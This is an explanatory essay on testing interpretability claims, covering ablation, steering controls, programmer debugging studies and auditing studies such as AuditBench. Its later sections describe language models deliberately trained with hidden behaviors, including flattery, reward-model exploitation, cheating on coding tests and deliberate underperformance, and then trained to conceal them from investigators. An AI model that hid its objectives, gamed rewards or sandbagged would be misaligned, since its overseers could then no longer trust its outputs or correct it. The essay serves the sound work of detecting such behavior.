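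Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in GPT-2's name task, and the seven that followed the same pattern were all counterweights. Gong and colleagues found that the backups contributed more with each main head they removed, which fits this gradual picture. But the detailed evidence for the straight line comes from a single true-or-false task.

If Q is an inactive backup for a faulty part, ablating Q alone changes nothing, and the investigator has to ablate both parts to stop the failure. If Q has been suppressing the bad answer, ablating it alone makes the failure more likely. The investigator should therefore record increases in the failure rate as well as decreases.

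Either way, the effect of one part depends on the others. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard patching scores mix a part's own effect with its interactions with other parts. In the same GPT-2 circuit, this mixing made some parts look unimportant and exaggerated the importance of others.

A large effect from ablating a group of components doesn't by itself prove that they are redundant. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models pictures of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what color strawberries usually are. They studied cases where the model correctly said red. Ablating a small group of attention heads, 2.5 to 4.8% of the total, changed 68 to 96% of these answers to the color in the picture. For 85.5% of the answers that the group changed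 in Qwen-VL 7B, ablating any one head alone was not enough to change the answer, compared with 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B.

The heads may be backups for each other, or their effects may simply add up. If five heads each contribute 1 point to a lead of 3, removing any one leaves the answer unchanged, even though none of them compensates for another. To tell these cases apart, the investigator has to measure how much each removal reduces the lead. Removing all the heads together reduces it by the sum of the individual reductions if their effects add up, and by more than that if the heads compensate for each other.

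*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses a comparison that needs only three ablations. In a group of heads involved in continuing repeated text, it removes the five best-known heads, then only the rest of the group, then the whole group. If the losses from removing the two parts don't sum to the loss from removing the whole group, the study treats the mismatch as a sign of redundancy. It repeated this comparison on six models. An investigator could do the same with the top few suspects and a larger group of related latents. Removing a larger group also does more general damage, so the test should include random groups of the same size and some unrelated prompts.

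### Grouping a model's failures

Before ranking concepts, an investigator can group the failures by which changes to the prompt prevent them. For the health chatbot, one change would be to remove any mention of a folk remedy, and another would be to remove the user's own diagnosis. The investigator tries each change alone and then both together:

| Failure disappears after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
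| Only one of the changes | A fault that depends on what that change removed |
| Either change alone | Two causes that must combine |
| Both changes together, but neither alone | Two causes, either of which is enough |
| None of these | Some other cause, so leave it out of these groups |

This grouping method works better than grouping prompts by subject, since a single fault can affect many subjects. It also doesn't use the activations that the investigator will later rank. The investigator should compare every group with all the passes and set aside some failures from each group for testing the suspects.

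Ablation results and suspect rankings can both help reveal a wrong grouping. If ablating a group's top suspect stops only half of the group's failures, the group probably contains more than one cause, or another part of the model is compensating. If the same suspect ranks first in several groups, the investigator may have mistakenly separated failures that share one fault. But the suspect could also be a bystander like C, or a concept that makes many kinds of bad behavior more likely, as the provocative latent may do.

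Another check is to compare the investigator's groups with random groups of the same sizes. A random split of the 100 health failures into groups of 60 and 40 would give A a score of about 0.775 in both, and C would still come first with 0.866 and 0.816. The correct groups raise A and B to 1.0. If the investigator's groups do no better than random ones, they contain no useful information about the causes.

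Good scores are not enough to show that a concept caused a group of failures if the investigator formed the groups from the activations. Suppose a concept for headaches is active in 30 of the failures and in no passes. If the investigator groups those 30 failures together, the concept gets a perfect score of 1.0, even if it had no influence on the advice. New failures sorted the same way could give the same result. Ablating the concept would reveal the mistake if the chatbot still gave the same bad advice about headaches.

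## Testing a suspected concept by changing it

Many interpretability papers rely on the argument that a concept is the cause of a failure if suppressing the concept removes the failure and adding it produces the failure. OpenAI's steering experiments tested suspected concepts this way.

The program mid() shows a weakness in the argument. Its fault is in line 7, but changes to line 13, which prints the result, can both remove failures and cause them. Rewriting line 13 to compute the middle number from scratch would correct the failure on the input 2, 1, 3, while rewriting it to print the smallest number would cause new failures.

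### Necessary, sufficient or just convenient

An experiment that changes part of a model can support different claims, depending on the change:

| Claim about the part | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The failure depended on it | Ablate it in failing runs and see whether the failures stop | Whether the ablation just damaged the model |
| It is enough to produce the failure | Copy its activity from a failing run into a passing run and see whether the failure appears | Whether other parts would do the same |
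| It is a place from which behavior can be controlled | Search for any edit there that changes the behavior | Whether the part had anything to do with the original failure |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, calls a part necessary if it passes the ablation test and sufficient if it passes the copying test. A part can pass only one of these tests. For example, when two concepts cause a failure only in combination, each is necessary but not sufficient. If either concept alone can cause the failure, each is sufficient but not necessary.

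Line 13 of mid() is necessary for the wrong output, because the program outputs nothing without it. It is also a convenient place to control the program, but neither of these facts makes it the fault.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found a gap between locating a fact and controlling it in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located facts with causal tracing, which identifies the layers that carry a fact. The model first completes a prompt such as "Paris is located in". The researchers then add random noise to the numbers that represent "Paris", which lowers the probability of the right answer, in one example from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copy the activations of a few adjacent layers from the clean run into the noisy one. The more of the lost probability this restores, the more information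 about the fact those layers carry.

Earlier researchers had used causal tracing to decide where to edit a model. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as "Italy". They chose layer 6 of GPT-J from tracing results averaged over many facts, and ROME worked well there. But tracing placed many individual facts in other layers. If location matters for editing, ROME should work better at layer 6 on facts that tracing places there than on facts it places elsewhere.

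Stronger tracing results did not go with more successful edits. Across 652 facts, the correlation between the two was slightly negative in one layer, at −0.13, and close to zero in most others. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME achieved on average 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain within a layer. However, Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other aims, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and the tracing results never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. Locating facts by setting activations to zero did not predict successful edits either.

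They suggest that editing one layer can override information from other layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Later results on unlearning (making a model forget something) are mixed. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that unlearning studies often report much better results from editing located weights than from editing random ones. It attributes this to the studies' focus on factual knowledge, and concludes that location doesn't help in the same way with skills that depend mainly on attention heads. In a controlled experiment, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accurately identified where researchers had injected information into a model, but that location did not predict the better place to intervene. The same problem occurs in software when the best fix is on a different line from the root cause.

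### Truthfulness at random attention heads

Hase and colleagues showed that knowing a location may not help with editing. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the reverse, whether a successful edit shows that a behavior is located where the edit was made.

They repeated an experiment on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's activations whether an answer is true. They then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

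To edit a head, they subtracted its average activation on false answers from its average on true ones, then added a multiple of the difference to the head's activation as the model generated its answers. They scored the new answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, so a model could not score well just by giving noncommittal answers.

They also drew 16 heads at random, edited them in the same way, and repeated this 16 times. Editing the selected heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. Many papers would include no further tests, because the selected heads outperformed a random control.

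But Wang and Veitch suspected that much better edits were possible. They turned the questions into 6,560 pairs, each with a true and a false answer, and trained an edit that made the model favor the true ones. The edit consisted of a direction for each head and a strength that varied with the activations. When the edit could use every head, the model became almost as truthful and informative as the scoring allowed. They treated this as the best achievable result and then restricted the edit to a few heads.

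| Edit | 16 heads selected by probes | 16 random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | Clear improvement | Often no noticeable effect |
| Trained edit | About as good as editing all heads | Often equally good |

The random heads were the same ones that had seemed useless before. Sixteen heads might still give an edit a lot of freedom, so Wang and Veitch also trained edits at 24 randomly chosen single heads. Edits at five of these heads were as effective as editing the whole model, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the 24 are representative, about 95 to 415 of the model's 1,024 heads would work equally well.

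The weaker edits had made the selected heads look special because the selection and the edit used the same activations. Suppose true and false answers are 2 units apart in a selected head and 0.1 units apart in a random one, and a limited sample adds an error of about 0.2 units to both estimates. The edit to the selected head then points in almost exactly the right direction, but the edit to the random head is mostly error. The selected heads were therefore being compared with random heads that had received worse edits.

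The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only compares the probabilities of given answers. They may therefore have some connection to what the model represents as true, though Wang and Veitch don't consider this rigorous evidence. They tested only one small model and one broad behavior, but one clear case is enough to show that a successful edit can't establish a location by itself. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* closes by allowing several meanings of "localization", but none in which the location is only as good as a random one.

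Other experiments confirm that a random control needs as much tuning as the suspected concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compared steering at a fixed strength with steering at a strength that a trained component adjusts to the context. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy over 11 tasks.

| Steering direction | Fixed strength | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|
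| Chosen with a probe | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| Random | 24.7% | 63.1% |
| A single neuron in each layer | 19.3% | 67.2% |

With learned strengths, random directions and single neurons did about as well as the chosen directions on six of the 11 tasks. They did much worse on average, so the choice of direction still mattered.

Even a simple search over settings can improve the results of a random steering direction. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tried different layers, strengths and positions for both its own steering directions and random ones. On one dataset, the random directions came within 0.19 to 1.29 percentage points of the paper's own.

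### What did cause an output and what could

Defenders of localization can reply that the trained edits at random heads put something new into the model. Wang and Veitch trained the edits on thousands of answers marked as true or false, and a head may only have been a convenient place to insert that information. Similarly, line 13 of mid() is only a convenient place to insert new code if a programmer rewrites it to calculate the middle number.

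Setting a part to its average removes whatever was particular to its activity in that run and adds no such information. Ablation therefore tests what did cause an output, whereas an optimized edit tests what could cause a different one. Hase and colleagues similarly conclude that causal tracing and editing test different things, so a failed edit doesn't necessarily discredit the tracing.

Given this reply, much of the ablation evidence still holds. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) studied latents that help a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. Ablating nine selected latents together reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating other sets of nine latents, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left an average accuracy of 93.6%. The selected latents evidently contributed to the answers, and this would be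 true even if edits elsewhere also succeeded.

The reply does not justify the claim about the 16 heads in Alpaca. These heads may have caused some of the model's original truthful answers, but the edits can't show that they did. Similarly, adding the "provocative" latent to a well-behaved model does not show that the latent caused the failures of a different model that misbehaves.

Ablation can miss redundant causes, and it can put a model into a state that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping individual values between natural activations will eventually produce unnatural combinations, except in special cases. Similarly, combining an ordinary adult's height with an ordinary toddler's weight would describe no real person.

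They give an example of how this can mislead. A small network has three units and chooses class A if their total activity is above zero. Natural examples of class A activate the first or second unit, and natural examples of class B activate none. The researchers add the average difference between the classes to an example of class B. The network then chooses class A, as expected, but its entire score of 0.5 comes from the third unit, which no natural example activates.

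In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether interventions work through such routes in language models. They added pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers didn't change. The researchers then switched the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them.

In one task, the model had to continue a sentence like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen used distributed alignment search to learn a direction that would switch the answer. With three of the four types of planted pathway, 81 to 100% of the successful interventions got more than half of their effect from that pathway, which was an easier route than the model's own.

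The results for unmodified models were more reassuring. When Liu and Chen used standard interventions, at most 0.8% of the successes relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range. But the same check detected almost none of the planted pathways in which every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual, so it can't rule out hidden pathways of that type.

In GPT-2, Liu and Chen steered the search away from the planted pathways by penalizing unnatural activity in later layers. On the "he" or "she" task, the share of successes that relied mainly on a planted pathway fell from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. A similar penalty would be worth trying when an investigator has to learn an edit, though they tested theirs on only one small model.

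Some claims about location therefore hold up once we distinguish what did cause a behavior from what could change it, but only if the intervention stays close to the model's natural activity and outperforms suitable controls. For repairs, finding something that could change the behavior may be enough. A developer who only wants a chatbot to stop agreeing with false suspicions can make the edit wherever it works best.

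### Matching the claim to the test

In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) separate questions about association, intervention and individual cases. They use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Question | What the answer can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Does activity in this layer go along with refusal? | The activity helps predict refusal | The layer produces refusal |
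| Does changing the activity change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or the effect will carry over to new prompts |
| Would the model have refused this particular request if the activity had been different? | The change would have led to refusal in this run | The same is true of other requests |

Ochiai scores measure association, while ablation and steering test the effects of an intervention. The claim that a concept caused a particular bad answer is about a single case. To test it, an investigator can often rerun the same prompt with the concept ablated, but has to specify what else is allowed to change.

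In the earlier example of part P and its backup Q, removing P lowers the bad answer's score by 0.2 if Q can respond, but by 2.0 if the investigator holds Q at its original activity. Both results are correct. The 2.0 drop measures what P contributed in the original run, and the 0.2 drop predicts how much removing P would help.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. These judgments depend on how one reads words like "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

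### Convincing explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. For instance, they have used sparse autoencoders to find apparently interpretable latents in random transformers.

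The proposed test is to apply the same method to the trained network and to many randomized copies:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

In one experiment, researchers trained probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than the same kind of probe trained on 100 random versions of BERT. Even a random network can preserve differences between words, and a probe can learn to use them.

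Other results passed the test. Probes predicted the locations of places significantly better from the final layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, than from copies whose layers had random weights.

A fully random network is a weak control for a chatbot's failures because it can't hold a conversation. Shuffling the labels is more useful. With 148 pairs of answers, an investigator could randomly choose which answer in each pair counts as bad, rank the latents again and steer with the new top 100. If these latents change the behavior as much as the original ones do, successful steering is weak evidence for the ranking. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests resetting only one block of the network or using a partly trained copy.

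An explanation that beats these controls may not be the only one that fits. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A explains every output, and so does one containing only B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation containing only B. Doing the same to B rules out the explanation containing only A. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the possible explanations.

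### A protocol for interventions

Suppose the suspect is a latent for agreement in the chatbot that validates false suspicions. The investigator could test it in five steps:

1. Write down whether the claim is that the latent is necessary, that it is sufficient, or only that it is a useful place for a repair.
2. Set aside failures that played no part in finding the latent or tuning the edit. Include new subjects and wordings, because an edit may work only on prompts like those used to develop it.
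3. Set the latent to its average in the failing runs. In passing runs, copy in its activity from comparable failing runs. Avoid exaggerated strengths, and check whether later layers show unusual activity.
4. Repeat the tests with random latents and with latents matched for how often and how strongly they are active. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used five controls of matched strength for each latent and measured them at the same positions in the text. If the investigator tunes or trains an edit to the suspect, the controls need the same data and the same number of attempts.
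5. Measure the effects on correct behavior. A chatbot that contradicts everyone would no longer validate false suspicions, so the test should include users who are right. A repair can also raise accuracy just by favoring one answer, as one of the weight edits did by making "yes" more likely. Specialized tests are important too, because *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* found that steering toward one task barely affected broad instruction following but could do considerable harm to narrower skills.

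The table gives possible results for 100 failures that the investigator set aside. The numbers are the failures that each change stops.

| Ablate the suspect | Ablate a matched control | Trained edit at the suspect | Trained edit at a control | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5 | 90 | 90 | The suspect contributed to most of the failures, though repairs work elsewhere too |
| 70 | 65 | 90 | 90 | The ablation probably does general damage |
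| 5 | 5 | 90 | 30 | The suspect is a good place for a repair, but there is little sign that it caused the failures |
| 5 | 5 | 90 | 90 | Nothing distinguishes the suspect, unless a backup hides its effect |

If possible, the investigator should also run the full procedure on a model with a planted cause. *LACUNA* (2026) provides models with injected knowledge stored in known weights. It points out that comparing two localization methods measures only whether they agree, and both may be wrong. To test a suspected concept, the investigator could train a model so that its failure depends on a known direction in the activations, then confirm that it does. The investigator should then count how often the tests identify that direction and how often they wrongly accept a control. The repair should be scored separately, because an edit can stop the failure without changing the planted cause.

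## Testing whether the ranking helps an investigator

A ranking can put the fault near the top and still be useless to the person debugging. They might ignore the list, stop trusting it after a few wrong entries, or read the faulty line without seeing what is wrong with it. Top-k and similar scores don't measure any of this. To test whether a ranking helps, researchers have to give it to some investigators and not to others, as in the study where developers chose the correct repair more often with DEFault++.

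### Programmers with a ranked list

Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, gave 34 graduate students two programs to debug. In a version of Tetris, a square block rose when the player rotated it, because the program gave it the wrong number of orientations. NanoXML, a library that reads XML files, wrongly reported that an opening and a closing tag did not match. The students had 30 minutes per task to find the cause and propose a fix. The tool was a list of lines ranked by Tarantula, and clicking an entry opened that line in the editor.

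The main experiment had 24 students in two groups. One group used the list for Tetris and an ordinary debugger for NanoXML, and the other did the reverse. The table gives their average times in minutes and seconds.

| Task and students | With the list | Without it | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris, all students | 12:42 | 14:14 | No |
| Tetris, the ten who finished both tasks | 8:51 | 14:28 | Yes |
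| NanoXML | 20:16 | 22:30 | No |

The list clearly helped only the ten strongest students, and only on the easier task, Tetris. That result is less certain because Parnin and Orso picked out these students afterward by how well they had done, but a pilot with another 34 students had also found a significant benefit on Tetris. The list was less useful on NanoXML because that failure came with a stack trace, a record of which functions were running when the program stopped, which gave everyone a place to start.

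The other ten students used the list for both tasks. For some of them, Parnin and Orso moved the Tetris fault down from 7th place to 35th and the NanoXML fault up from 83rd to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect, and the students with the better NanoXML ranking were slower, at 18:30 compared with 15:12. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a real effect. But four students got around the worse Tetris ranking by visiting the third-ranked line, which was in the same function as the fault.

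Most students did not read the list in order. In 37% of their moves they jumped more than one place, and they changed direction about ten times on average. They often looked for lines that matched a guess they already had. Only the students who finished neither task went through the list mostly in order.

Reaching the fault was not enough either. Of the ten students who clicked on the faulty line, one stopped using the tool at that point, and the others kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Soremekun and colleagues later questioned the assumption that reaching the fault is enough.

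The list may have helped in a way that the times don't measure. Several students without it stopped the Tetris block from rising by changing the rotation code, which left the wrong number of orientations in place. No student who used the list to fix the fault did this.

### Why later studies disagreed

Two studies from 2016 reached opposite conclusions. Xie and colleagues gave third-year college students an Ochiai ranking for 17 tasks with artificial faults, in programs of 17 to 500 lines. *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2016) reports that Xie's group concluded such rankings could slightly weaken programmers' ability to find faults. A programmer can read a program this short from beginning to end, so a ranking may mainly be a distraction.

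Xia and colleagues found a large benefit. They asked 36 professional programmers to fix real bugs from four Java projects, four bugs each. Two of the three groups got a list of ten suspicious lines. The researchers made these lists themselves instead of using a real tool. They ordered lines from the failing run at random, then placed the fault where they wanted it. They didn't tell the participants how good their list was.

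| Group | Bugs fixed | Average time per fixed bug |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in places 1 to 5 | 98% | 11 minutes |
| Fault in places 6 to 10 | 94% | 16 minutes |
| No list | 77% | 26 minutes |

One bug involved the expression "dim / 2", which drops the fraction when dim is odd. None of the three programmers without a list fixed it. One of them suspected a loss of precision, but the failing run included too many calculations to tell which was wrong. All three programmers whose list ranked the fault in the top five fixed it, in 7 to 16 minutes.

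Each group had only 12 people, so differences in skill could explain part of the gap. But different rankings probably explain most of the disagreement with Parnin and Orso. A fault that moves from 83rd to 16th place is still too far down for most people to find by reading. In the study by Xia and colleagues, three-quarters of participants checked the first five lines in order, but only a third checked the first six in order.

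Xia and colleagues' lists were also much more reliable than those existing tools produce, since the fault was always in the top ten. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, Ochiai placed fewer than half of the real faults in its top ten. Xia and colleagues therefore showed that a good ranking helps, but not that existing tools provide one often enough.

A tool can also help by explaining a failure instead of ranking lines. Parnin and Orso describe Whyline, which lets a programmer click on part of a program's display and ask, for example, why a rectangle is blue. In a study with 20 people and two real bugs, people using Whyline finished twice as fast as people using a traditional debugger.

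### An AI agent as the investigator

For language models, an AI agent can take the programmer's place. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behavior with either sample conversations or synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a standard method or a stronger one that also penalizes confessions. Combining the two ways of planting a behavior with the two ways of discouraging confession gives four models per behavior.

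The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every model.

In the results that Sheshadri and colleagues published in March 2026, success was about 37% with chat alone and above 50% with the best tools. They also discovered that faulty training examples had taught some of the models to write the user's messages as well as their own. They retrained those models and reran the experiments, which gave these averages:

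| What the agent had besides chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Simulated users with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Chosen openings with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads the model's internals. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. With simulated users, it writes the user's message instead of the assistant's, and with chosen openings, its answer must begin with words the investigator picks. A second language model writes up to 100 prompts at a time for these tools. Without the second model's prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone, so the benefit came from having many different prompts.

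The interpretability tools helped mainly on the easier models. For models trained on documents and given the standard training against confessing, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% with the five internal tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. For models trained on conversations, the tools made almost no difference. When the training against confessing was stronger, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with the tools than without them.

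The two best of the five methods were activation oracles, which describe activations in words, and steering with a direction taken from prompts that draw out confessions. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model, and steering toward honesty did harm on every type.

In a few cases, a tool helped much more than it did on average. One model expresses skepticism of regulation whenever a conversation turns to specific AI laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it received latents related to AI governance and regulation, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. (A caption in the blog post names a different behavior, but the paper confirms it was this one.) The agent did even better with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the varied-prompt tools.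 The researchers had tuned their tools' settings on 12 models, including this one, which may have made the tools look better.

No internal tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. When the agent had the model simulate varied users, some of the simulated users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then told the model the same thing about itself, noticed the extra praise, and identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

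Even the best tool's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Text completion with varied prompts succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs for the two types of document-trained models. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the conversation-trained ones. On the hardest type, which was trained on conversations and more strongly trained against confessing, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 points.

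### When good evidence did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also judged the tools' output without the agent. In one test, a language model that knew the hidden behavior checked whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools passed such tests but did not help the agent. The researchers suggest three reasons, each similar to a problem Parnin and Orso's students had.

First, the agent never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could choose the opening of an answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. Several of Parnin and Orso's students also stopped using their tool on NanoXML, but only after they had tried it and found too many irrelevant lines.

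Second, misleading output distracted the agent from better strategies. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those. The test summaries had a similar effect. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries tested ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation. Out of 64 runs, agents with summaries found the model that defers to users in 41, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they found the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

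The students distrusted a noisy list and went back to the debugger, so the list probably did them little harm. The agent relied too heavily on noisy output and did worse than it would have with no tool.

Third, coming up with the right explanation is harder than recognizing evidence for it. For a model that cheats by writing code to fit specific tests, the autoencoder returned a latent about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Someone who already knows about the cheating will find that latent very informative. The students who kept searching after clicking on the faulty line had the same difficulty.

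Knowing what had gone wrong gave the students one advantage over the agent, because they could skip lines unrelated to rotation or squares. In NanoXML, filtering the list for words such as "colon" or "prefix" would have brought the fault into the top five. The agent had no description of a failure, so it had no obvious words to search for.

### Naming a behavior or finding its cause

AuditBench measures whether an investigator agent can name a hidden behavior. This is closer to discovering that a program has a bug than to finding the faulty line. The agent can succeed without learning anything about the model's internals, and it often did so when the hidden behavior was flattery, which shows up in ordinary answers. A tool that locates causes well might therefore do poorly on AuditBench, and vice versa.

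Allowing ten guesses makes the task even easier because, as with a top-10 score, only one has to be right. An investigator who always included flattery among the ten would succeed on every flattery model without even examining it. A developer who received the ten guesses as a report would have to check up to nine wrong ones for each correct one.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) set a more demanding test. The researchers made up 52 errors in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about them. One error was giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these errors, and it also exploited others that it had only read about. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly.

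Four research teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. They had to explain the cause of one odd behavior and list others with the same cause. Three teams succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that discussed the errors. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. They gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and looked at which latents became active, and one of these latents led to the crucial documents. The researchers later searched the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence. This worked equally well, so the team's success is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first seemed.

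The autoencoder had a clearer advantage when the investigation started from a symptom, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the data for text similar to the recipe found only recipes. But latents about errors in reward models were active while the model wrote it, and turning them on and off influenced whether the model added chocolate. AuditBench does not require this kind of evidence about an internal cause.

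A later test with a copy of this model shows that a method can identify some of a model's behaviors without identifying the goal behind them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known behaviors to train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own behaviors. With the add-on, the copy reported 16 of the 52 behaviors, compared with 2 without it, but it never reported that it was trying to please reward models. On AuditBench, the same approach succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best earlier method that used model internals.

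### Comparing a model with its original

Some of the highest scores on AuditBench come from comparing the suspicious model with the model it was fine-tuned from. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a method that calculates how fine-tuning changed each weight matrix and keeps only the strongest component of the change. The idea is that this component might contain the hidden behavior but not the training against confessing it. The resulting model then answers 15 questions about its quirks, and GPT-5 makes ten guesses based on the answers.

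The method succeeded on 85 to 98% of the models trained on documents, but only 18 to 38% of those trained on conversations. Nobody has confirmed why it works. The model that tries to please reward models has 52 behaviors instead of one, and the method found none of them. It found three when it kept three components of the change instead of one.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Sheshadri and colleagues, because the investigator here was GPT-5 instead of Claude Haiku 4.5. The method also needs the original model, which an outside auditor may not have. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports similar performance from a method that doesn't read the model's internals. That method exaggerates the differences between the suspicious model's word scores and those of a reference model, which can be a model with a safety prompt instead of the original.

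Other comparisons give reason to test simple methods. According to *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing (2026)*, a method based on an ordinary language model described differences between models about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* found that when the change was subtle, agents able to compare two models outperformed those that saw only one. But on a model with a planted secret behavior, the agents missed that behavior, though they found real differences.

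### Designing a fair trial

Researchers running a localization trial should tell the investigators what failure to look for, so that the trial tests their ability to explain the failure rather than discover it. Suppose the researchers prepare 24 chatbots. In 16, a planted fault works through a known latent. The other eight are healthy but had similar training on a harmless subject. Each chatbot comes with a user complaint. For the healthy ones, the complaint is about a single bad answer that the chatbot gave by chance.

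The researchers then assign investigators at random to three groups:

- One group gets no ranking.
- One gets a list of ten latents with the responsible one among the first five.
- One gets a false list that looks just as convincing, such as the list for a different faulty chatbot.

A chatbot with no fault has no responsible latent, so neither of its lists would contain one. The researchers should warn everyone that a list may be wrong, without saying which ones are.

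The groups should otherwise have the same tools, including the ability to ablate any latent. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) controlled for access in this way in *Diff Mining*. They compared an agent that had a ranked list of the words fine-tuning had made more likely with an agent that had no list. Both agents could question the original and fine-tuned models, so extra access could not explain the better results with the list.

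The budget has to include the time it takes to make the list. Parnin and Orso point out that collecting coverage and labeling tests can take more time than the list saves. If the ranking takes an hour of computing, the group without a ranking should get an hour of computing too. That group could use the hour to run varied prompts, which worked best in AuditBench.

Investigators should either report no fault or submit one diagnosis that names the latent they think is responsible and predicts which of 20 new prompts will cause the failure. The predictions help expose vague diagnoses, which might satisfy a lenient judge but won't predict the failures accurately.

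The repair needs a separate score, based on how many new failures it prevents and how many correct answers it spoils.

False positives include naming a latent that did not cause the fault and reporting a fault in a healthy chatbot. Shenoy and colleagues' results show why healthy controls matter. With their add-on, two models that deliberately underperformed on tests described such behavior in 33.0% of answers, but similar models that did not underperform also described it in 15.8% of theirs. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning (2026)* also includes controls, using pairs of models that differ only in whether they have the hidden behavior.

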